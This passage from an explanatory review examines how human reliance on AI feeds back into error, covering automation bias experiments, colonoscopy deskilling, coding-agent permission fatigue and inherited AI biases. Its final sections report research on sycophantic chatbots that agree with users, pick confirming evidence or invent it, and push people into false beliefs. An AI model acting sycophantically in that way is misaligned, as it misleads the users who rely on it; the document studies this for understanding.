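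People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Chatbot users who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. People who said they trusted AI were much more likely to follow its mistakes.

In the second and third experiments, some people had 30 seconds per puzzle. Others earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Shaw and Nave also pooled all three experiments. The table shows what people did after opening the chatbot and receiving a wrong answer. The first column is approximate because it is calculated from the rounded changes that Shaw and Nave report.

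| Response to a wrong answer | Ordinary conditions | 30-second limit | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 76% | 80% | 58% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% | 37% |
| Rejected it and answered wrongly | 6% | 14% | 5% |

Gupta (2026) cites these results in a student newspaper column on military AI, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*. The column reports that people followed the assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong, and that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" of surrendering to it instead of overriding it. Both figures are correct, since the pooled rate was 73.2% and the odds ratio was 3.19. The second is easy to misread, though, because tripling the odds does not mean that people followed the chatbot three times as often.

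In the table, the odds of following the wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle rise from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1, mainly because successful corrections became rare. The rate of following the wrong answer rose by only about four percentage points. Within the second experiment, it fell slightly, from 74.6% without a time limit to 72.3% with one. The odds ratio estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. A safer reading is that people in a hurry were less able to work out the right answer. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut their accuracy from 47% to 33%.

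Monetary rewards and feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, they raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share of right answers that people followed from 87.6% to 92.2%. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which signal detection theory calls higher sensitivity, but they still followed most of the wrong answers. Because the experiment gave the same people both the money and the feedback, its results don't separate their effects.

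The work is a preprint, and short puzzles with pennies at stake are very different from decisions in a hospital. People with more at risk may check the advice more carefully. However, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice.

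### When people reject the machine instead

People can also reject a machine that is better than they are, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose its forecasts over a person's, even if they had seen it outperform the person. By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people started out favoring algorithms, giving the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person.

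The two findings are compatible. In the experiments on aversion, people saw the algorithm make errors before deciding whether to use it, while people asked for a one-off estimate had seen none. People change their minds about an algorithm when they recognise its errors. A radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion and never learns the patient's outcome has no reason to trust the system less.

The Wharton experiments included both people who followed the chatbot and people who avoided it. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy did not depend significantly on whether it was set to be right or wrong. Among the others, those with no time limit got 80% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 20% when it was wrong. An average follow rate for the whole group would therefore describe very few of its members. Avoiding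 the chatbot was also not aversion in the strict sense, because a chatbot that is wrong half the time is not clearly better than a capable person's own reasoning.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that other information called into question, and believed that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, which is the most direct challenge to the idea that people generally defer to machines.

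The second experiment did find that people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it among the civil servants, whom they surveyed shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped authorities wrongly accuse families of childcare-benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If people do follow advice selectively, they could pass on a large bias against one group even if they don't follow advice very often overall.

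### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from what they compare. Skitka's simulator experiment compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiments compared a machine with a human adviser. Someone who follows all bad advice, whoever gives it, would show strong automation bias in the mammography experiment and none in the Dutch ones. For a feedback loop, the comparison with no aid matters most, because it shows how many errors the machine's output adds. The Dutch results also matter, because if people defer to human advisers just as readily, replacing the software with a person giving the same advice would not make them more careful.

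How easily people can check the machine also matters. Students could resolve the engine scenario by comparing two stated reliabilities, and they did so without bias. In the flight simulator, the correct reading was on the screen, but they had to look away from the steering task to find it. A mammogram is harder still to check because looking at it does not settle the right rating, and a radiologist who doubts her own reading has good reason to give the software some weight. Experience may have helped in that experiment because experts have stronger opinions of their own to set against a wrong suggestion.

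The effects of a time limit are less predictable than the attention account might suggest. A limit gives people less time to check the machine's answer, but it can also stop those who distrust the answer from finding a better one, as the Wharton experiments show. A limit too short for people to consult the machine would presumably reduce commission errors and increase the errors people make on their own.

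There is little evidence on whether higher stakes make people less likely to follow a machine's mistakes. In the engine scenario, the distance to the nearest airport made no difference, but nobody's life was really at risk. The Wharton rewards helped, but they came with feedback, which may explain some of the improvement. Raising the stakes probably helps more when people have a practical way to check the machine's answers, because they can't tell which answers are wrong just by worrying about them.

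### When following is reasonable

A high commission error rate can result from a sensible policy. Suppose an aid is right in 95% of cases, a doctor working alone is right in 80%, and she cannot tell which of the aid's answers are wrong. If she always follows the aid, her error rate is 5%, but an experimenter who looked only at the cases where the aid was wrong would record a commission error rate of 100%. If she followed her own judgement whenever the two disagreed, she would reject every mistake she disagreed with but be wrong in 20% of all cases.

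Checking also takes time. If a machine errs on one case in 100, and a one-minute check of each case catches 60% of its errors, a reviewer spends about 167 minutes for each error caught. That time is well worth spending to catch a missed tumour, but probably not to catch a misfiled invoice. Shaw and Nave similarly concede that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

This defence does not explain all the experimental results. The students in the flight simulator knew that their gauges were always right, and could have caught each wrong instruction by glancing at them. The least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study changed so many right suggestions that they would have made fewer errors by copying the software, yet they also missed most of its mistakes. They had low sensitivity, meaning they were poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and following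 the software more or less often would not have fixed that.

Reasonable reliance also has a drawback that the individual doctor does not see. Always following the aid keeps her own error rate as low as she can make it, but if the aid's 5% of errors all lean the same way, her step in the feedback loop passes all of that bias into the patients' records.

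## How does experience with a system change how closely people check it?

People decide how closely to check a system based partly on the errors they have seen it make, but they find most of those errors only by checking. Someone who checks less therefore finds fewer errors, and the system then seems to need even less checking.

### How less checking hides errors

Suppose a system errs on 5 of every 100 outputs, and a reviewer recognises every error she looks at. If she checks all 100, she finds 5 errors and puts the error rate at 5%. If she checks a random 20, she finds 1 error on average, which is still 5% of the outputs she checked. But if she counts the 80 unchecked outputs as correct, she divides by 100 and believes the rate is 1%. About one time in three, she finds no errors in the 20 she checks.

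Now suppose she makes that mistake every time, expecting each batch of 100 outputs to contain only as many errors as she found in the last, and checks ten outputs for each error she expects. After finding 5 errors in the first batch, she checks 50 outputs in the second and finds 2.5 errors on average. She checks 25 in the third and finds 1.25. By the sixth batch she is checking about three outputs and missing nearly all of the errors, although the system's error rate hasn't changed.

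A better system makes this happen faster. If it errs on only 1 output in 100, the same rule takes her from 100 checks to 10 and then to 1. If its error rate later rises to 5%, perhaps because the cases have changed, she is unlikely to notice.

Dividing the errors a reviewer finds by the number of outputs she checks gives a reliable error rate only if she picks the outputs at random. People often check outputs that look odd, so they learn little about errors that look normal. The feedback loop is weaker where errors are obvious without checking, as when a program crashes, or where someone plants known errors to test the reviewer.

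### First impressions and attitudes to AI

If people learn from the errors they see, a system's early performance should affect how they treat its later output. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 paid online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures, so they controlled the errors. The first three figures were all correct for some participants, chosen at random, and all wrong for the rest. Everyone then judged the same seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

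The first three figures made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure on its own. The study's design could also explain the result. By their description, participants received no feedback, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to think badly of the system. And more than half of the later figures were wrong, so anyone who began with a good impression of the system would soon have encountered evidence against it.

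Early success may matter more in other settings. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Ten tables are also too few to show what happens after months of good results.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more of the wrong figures. The sceptics caught more errors and rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall.

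The sceptics' advantage may depend on how often the system errs. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured people who were quick to object. With a system that rarely errs, the same people could add more errors than they removed. They seem to have had a lower threshold for objecting, and the results don't establish that they were better at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

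Even a person who checks everything can misjudge a system, because some errors are easier to see than others. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. Someone who judged the system by the errors she noticed would conclude that its main weakness was copying numbers. Participants could also see errors where there were none. On one table, 79% of them rejected a correct figure.

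The effort of reporting an error also affects how many errors people report. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong, so they accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse. But if an organisation judges a system by how many errors its staff report, a longer reporting form could make the system look more reliable even if it makes just as many errors.

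Some participants could also earn a bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. Rewards did help in the Wharton chatbot experiments, but they came with immediate feedback.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

Seeing a failure helps a person only if she works out what caused it. That is difficult when the result comes after many decisions and several systems have given advice. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval strategy game, analysing the play of 26 people who each played six games.

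Each player commanded five aircraft and divided them between defending an aircraft carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend and another how many to send to attack. Both gave imperfect advice. The defensive adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft at once as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored higher by sending them later and a few at a time. The timing of attacks had less effect on the score.

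After a bad result, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late in the next game but left their defence unchanged. They were much less likely to switch after a good result. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy, and therefore the wrong adviser. They suggest that players associated losing with too little defence and so held back aircraft, without questioning how they were using their defensive aircraft.

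In a workplace, the same mistake would lead a person to check the more reliable of two systems more closely, but not the less reliable one. Experience would then make her more cautious but no more accurate.

The evidence for this is still thin. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from how people played, but holding back an attack can also be a sensible response to a loss. The study had no comparison group that learned the effect of each decision immediately, so it can't show that delay caused the mistake. Players could see the running score during the game but couldn't tell which decisions had produced it.

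### False alarms and rare errors

Too many false alarms can also stop people from checking. An operator who investigates twenty alarms and finds no faults learns, correctly, that most alarms are false. She starts to dismiss alarms faster, including some real ones. If a real fault does no visible damage at first, she counts it as another false alarm, which seems to confirm that she was right to ignore it. Engineers who respond to a missed fault by making the alarm more sensitive may make the problem worse, since she will hear more false alarms.

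A person in the trust loop stops looking for errors because she rarely finds any, but here she stops taking warnings seriously because they rarely point to a real problem. The overloaded operator in the earlier alarm example could have missed as many real faults without being tired, just by learning that about three in four alarms were false.

Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. A reviewer who rarely sees an error has few chances to learn what one looks like, and her attention may drift during long runs of correct output. She also has good reason to demand stronger evidence before objecting, as in the earlier signal detection example, so she lets a larger share of errors through.

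### Approving a coding agent's commands

AI agents can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, but they often have to ask permission first. Programmers who use them see many of these warnings but encounter few real dangers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of the company's coding agent, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

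Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run commands. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful person would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but plans may be easier to judge than commands, or more often not what the user wanted.

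To measure how well people check permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

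We would expect this result from either false-alarm fatigue or the rarity of errors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. To do that, researchers would have to vary the share of dangerous commands while keeping the number of requests the same. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already handled 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

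Two other features of the study limit what we can conclude about ordinary work. The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. And Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, and the catch rate was only 13.6%, so real users could do much better than the testers and still perform poorly.

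The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 6 of the 116 it missed, about 5%. Their errors therefore overlapped with the software's, and having them review every command as well would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Many users also avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again before running shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off. Users who turn off the checks no longer see even the few requests that would have worried them.

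### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who has stopped checking a system's work can start again at any time, but she may have become worse at it. Loss of skill is a slower feedback loop than trust and is harder to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Loss of skill also makes further reliance more reasonable. If a doctor's unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while her software's stays at 95%, she has more reason to follow the software, and doing so gives her even less practice.

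The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Software can help by marking suspicious spots on the live video.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021, and published their results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. After the introduction, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews the results:

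| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The other differences could be due to chance. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work without help.

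The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that patients differed between the two periods, that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random, and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. However, the later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and that difference should have raised the detection rate slightly. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal changes could have contributed.

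The Hospitalist reports that detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. The larger fall could also be partly a statistical effect, because a centre that happened to have an unusually good first three months would probably have done worse in the next three anyway.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost their skill, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Zhou describes an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI help. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to mark a spot may search less actively when it is off, and could recover quickly once she noticed.

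*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a reply to the study, calls the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who have reliable help with spotting growths may put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about what they find. On this view, the change becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. The study didn't measure whether doctors improved at anything else, so it doesn't show whether reallocation occurred.

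Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test them. They also pointed out that earlier trials compared examinations with and without the software, and would overstate its benefit if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the average detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If every doctor in the comparison groups had lost six percentage points through using AI, three-quarters of that eight-point gain would disappear. But that is an extreme assumption, and Zhou notes that one would have to examine each trial to see whether those doctors had used AI at all.

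A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
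| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI, and neither group was significantly worse after using it than before. This does not rule out a loss of skill, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss. Since the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

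Pedersen and colleagues offer another reason for the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm might be temporary. However, Okumura and colleagues found no decline over about three years among doctors who also switched between working with and without AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), they suggest that some doctors may even have learned from the software, but add that observational data should be interpreted cautiously.

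Together, the colonoscopy studies make a short-term change in how doctors search more plausible than a permanent loss of skill. They provide less evidence about people who have never worked without AI. A trainee who has always had the software may lack the old habits that a doctor with 28 years' experience can return to when it is off.

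## Do people absorb a system's errors into their own judgement?

A trainee who has always worked with software may also learn its mistakes as if they were correct. This differs from automation bias because she then makes the error herself, before she sees the software's advice or after it is switched off. Researchers have produced this effect in simple tasks within a single session, but they have not established how long it lasts or whether it affects experienced professionals in the same way.

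### How a small lean grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main task, people saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, so anyone who called more than half of the sets sad was biased towards that answer.

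The researchers trained an image-recognition AI on 5,000 judgements from 50 people. For each set of faces, 50 new people then gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

| Who judged the faces | Sets called "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New people, before using the AI | 49.9% |
| New people, first block with the AI | 50.7% |
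| New people, last block with the AI | 61.4% |
| New people, average over all six blocks with the AI | 56.3% |

The figures for the new people include only the answers they gave before seeing the AI's judgements of the same faces. They could not have been copying those judgements, so they must have picked up the AI's general bias from earlier sets.

The AI amplified the bias because the first group's answers were noisy, matching the true answer only 63% of the time. Engineers train such a program to match as many of its training labels as possible. It does better by using the faces when they reliably predict the labels, and by guessing the more common label when they don't. For example, if the labels are random and 53% of them are "sad", a program that always answers "sad" matches 53% of them, while one that randomly answers "sad" 53% of the time matches about 50.2%.

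Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the AI on other labels. When they used correct labels but switched 3% of them to "sad", the AI also leaned towards "sad" by 3 percentage points. When they used random labels with the same 3-point lean, the AI called every set sad. This suggests that an AI is most likely to exaggerate a bias, even a small one, in work where people's judgements are inconsistent.

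The average lean roughly doubled, from 3.1 points in the first group to 6.3 in the new people, whose lean reached 11.4 by the last block. If the same thing happened every round, the loop gain would be well above 1. But the researchers did not train another AI on the new people's answers, so they measured only one trip around the loop, not its long-run behaviour. The first group's lean also came partly from inexperience. They called 56.7% of sets sad in their first block and 51.9% after that, so an AI trained only on their later answers would have had less bias to amplify.

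### Whether the partner is a person or an AI

When people took the AI's place, the bias towards answering "sad" did not grow significantly. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets themselves. They called 54.8% of the sets sad, which was not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 people then made judgements with those answers available to them, and their bias did not change significantly.

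This comparison alone can't show whether people trust an AI more than a person, because the AI's answers were also more biased. Glickman and Sharot therefore repeated the experiment with false labels, telling some people that the AI was another participant and others that a participant's answers came from an AI. The table shows how often people changed their answer when their partner disagreed.

| Source of the partner's answers | Described as an AI | Described as a person |
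|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| People | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The description affected these immediate changes much more than the true source did. The answers themselves mattered more for the bias that people learned over time. People who thought the AI was a person still increased the share of sets they called sad from 50.5% in the first block to 55.3% in the last, though they learned less of its bias than people who knew it was an AI.

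The result may still be consistent with Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiments, in which people followed an algorithm no more than a human expert, because the human partner here was an anonymous participant with no special skill. People may trust an AI more than a stranger but no more than an expert.

### Learning from accurate and biased systems

People also learned from an accurate AI. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people watched moving dots for one second and estimated the percentage moving right. They then saw an estimate from one of three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points, and one made equally large errors in both directions.

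After working with the biased algorithm, people overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 at the start. The noisy algorithm produced no significant bias. In a longer follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm and developed a bias of about 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's own.

The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and by 3.6 points in a longer follow-up. It showed them the correct percentage after every attempt, so any reliable feedback might have helped as much. People who used the biased algorithm relied on its faulty feedback in the same way. Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally.

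Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. They asked it for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

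Each set of images appeared for only 1.5 seconds, about as long as people look at a picture while scrolling on a phone. However, the question has no definite right answer, and the researchers asked it again right after showing the images. Some participants may have guessed what the experiment was about and answered accordingly.

### After the AI is withdrawn

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Participants examined images of invented tissue samples, each with 2,500 cells in two colours, and diagnosed an invented disease according to which colour was more common. A supposed AI diagnosed most samples correctly but was always wrong about one type, in which the colours were split 40 to 60. These samples were harder than most, but people working alone classified over 90% of them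 correctly.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten problem samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. Two more experiments, each with almost 200 online participants, added a phase in which the AI was off. The table gives error rates on the problem samples.

| Experiment | With the AI | Same people after it was withdrawn | People who had not used it |
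|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Third | 37% | 33% | 7% |

Subtracting the errors made by people who never used the AI gives a rough measure of how much of its effect remained. A little under half remained in the second experiment and almost nine-tenths in the third. Vicente and Matute don't explain why the two results differ so much. Errors on the other types of sample stayed at 5% or below, so people had not simply become careless.

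The bias also spread to samples the AI had never judged. In the third experiment, people classified five samples whose colours were split equally, so the instructions gave no right answer. People who had used the AI put 3.7 of the five, on average, in the category its errors favoured, compared with 2.7 for people who hadn't used it yet.

Practising without the AI first did not protect people from adopting its errors. Those who began the third experiment alone made errors on 7% of the problem samples, but on 37% once the AI started advising them. Noticing some of the AI's mistakes was not enough either, since 81% of participants in that experiment said they had done so. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that an explicit warning can reduce the effect.

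Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned the AI's bias, or may have needed time to start examining samples carefully again after relying on its labels. The results for the equally split samples favour learning, because people who were merely inattentive would have had no reason to prefer the AI's category. Participants could also have decided that the AI's labels reflected information about the disease that the instructions had left out, which would have been a reasonable guess because they had first heard of the disease minutes earlier.

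### How long it lasts, and what happens to experts

None of these experiments followed people beyond the session. Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their evidence comes from 25 to 40 further samples that people classified straight after using the AI. Glickman and Sharot say that further research must establish how long the effect lasts. A bias that disappears overnight would do little harm to someone who used the system once, but it could still matter to someone who used it every day.

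The participants were also students and online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. An experienced pathologist can compare the software's advice with thousands of past cases, and later tests sometimes show her that a diagnosis was wrong. Both should make her slower to adopt its errors. But she may use the same software for years, and she can rarely decide a case by a rule as simple as counting cells. The mammography experiment, in which experience gave some protection, tested radiologists only while the suggestions were on the screen, so it does not show how they would have read the next scan without suggestions.

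### Chatbots that agree

A chatbot can reinforce an error that began with the user. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she thinks a colleague is trying to get her fired. The chatbot agrees that this is plausible and lists signs that fit. She comes back more certain and describes her suspicion as a fact, which gives the chatbot a stronger claim to agree with. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train chatbots on users' ratings, and users often give high ratings to answers they agree with.

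*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. A user wants to know which of two claims is true and starts out 50% sure of each. In each round, she states one of the claims, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. With probability π, it reports the one piece of evidence that would best support the claim she stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly.

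The user assumes the chatbot is always honest and updates her belief by the rules of probability. Each message therefore multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To become 99% sure of the false claim, she needs 12 more messages supporting it than the truth.

If b is her current confidence in the truth, these assumptions imply:

chance that the next message supports the truth = 0.6(1 − π) + πb

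When π is 0, the chance is always 60%, so she tends to move towards the truth. When π is 0.5, the chance starts at 55% but falls below 50% once her confidence in the truth drops below 40%. Two misleading messages in a row at the start are enough to lower her confidence that far. From then on, she usually becomes more convinced of the falsehood, because she states it more often and the chatbot supports whatever she states.

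Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate (π) and counted the users who ever became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Almost none did with an honest chatbot. The share was significantly higher when π was 0.1 and reached half when π was 1. As a rough guide to real systems, they cite an estimate that leading models have sycophancy rates of 50% to 70%.

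Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence lowered the rate but did not remove the effect, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. When the user states the false claim, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, so a chatbot that always chose supporting evidence when it existed would back the claim that often without saying anything untrue. An honest chatbot would back it 40% of the time.

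Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. She could recognise a chatbot that almost always agreed with her and discount what it said, but she had more trouble with one that agreed some of the time, particularly if the facts it gave her were all true.

The model shows that a false belief can grow even when the user's only reasoning error is misplaced trust in the chatbot. It can't show how often this happens, because the simulated user has no friends, books or experience to consult, and a single outside source could stop the belief from growing.

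In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) reach a similar result with a chatbot that draws its examples from what the user already believes. On average, users get no closer to the truth. If 30 in 100 favour the right explanation at the start, about 30 will still favour it later, but all 100 will be more confident.

In an experiment to test this, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started with the example 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and a chatbot gave them a new example between rounds. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Seeing 8-10-12 would seem to confirm a guess of "increasing by two", while 2-8-14 would show that it was wrong.

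| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. All the examples in the confirming condition were true, so the harm came from how the chatbot selected them. The comparison with random examples was exploratory, and people shown random examples were more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating. The task was also a puzzle that takes about five minutes, and it doesn't involve the feelings people have about their politics or their families.

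Evidence from a wider range of decisions points the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning and then decided, either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

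This benefit was smaller when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, so agreement did push people towards their original view. But even then, people did not end up significantly further apart than they did without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery, and people's accuracy did improve on tasks with a right answer. In the number game, by contrast, an example chosen to fit a person's guess gave her almost no new information. Whether an agreeable chatbot does harm may therefore depend on how much new information it gives people.

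The study covered single decisions, and a feedback loop takes time to build. A user who raises the same suspicion every night for a month gives the chatbot many more chances to reinforce it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that regular AI users were more vulnerable, but they did not track anyone's beliefs over repeated conversations.

People's judgement of personal conflicts may be more susceptible to a chatbot's errors, because the chatbot gets only one side of the story. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. According to Batista and Griffiths's summary, those with a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted the AI more. The study compared them with people whose AI the researchers had made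 less agreeable, so it doesn't show how people would have felt without any AI.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which had the longest follow-up at three weeks, reports that people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family. The study measured relationships, not the accuracy of people's beliefs, but friends and family are also the people most likely to question a mistaken belief.

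In the most extreme cases, users become deluded. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5% of the chatbot messages in the logs it analyses told users that they or their ideas had great significance. Such logs show what the feedback loop looks like in these cases, but not how common the cases are or how many of the users would have become deluded without a chatbot.

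### Changing what people see

A loop can also pass on less bias if someone changes which judgements it carries. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, using a loop of people with software choosing what they saw. Participants judged whether a display had more green or more blue dots. They were paid for right answers, but also for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. The second payment tempted them to see more of that colour than there was.

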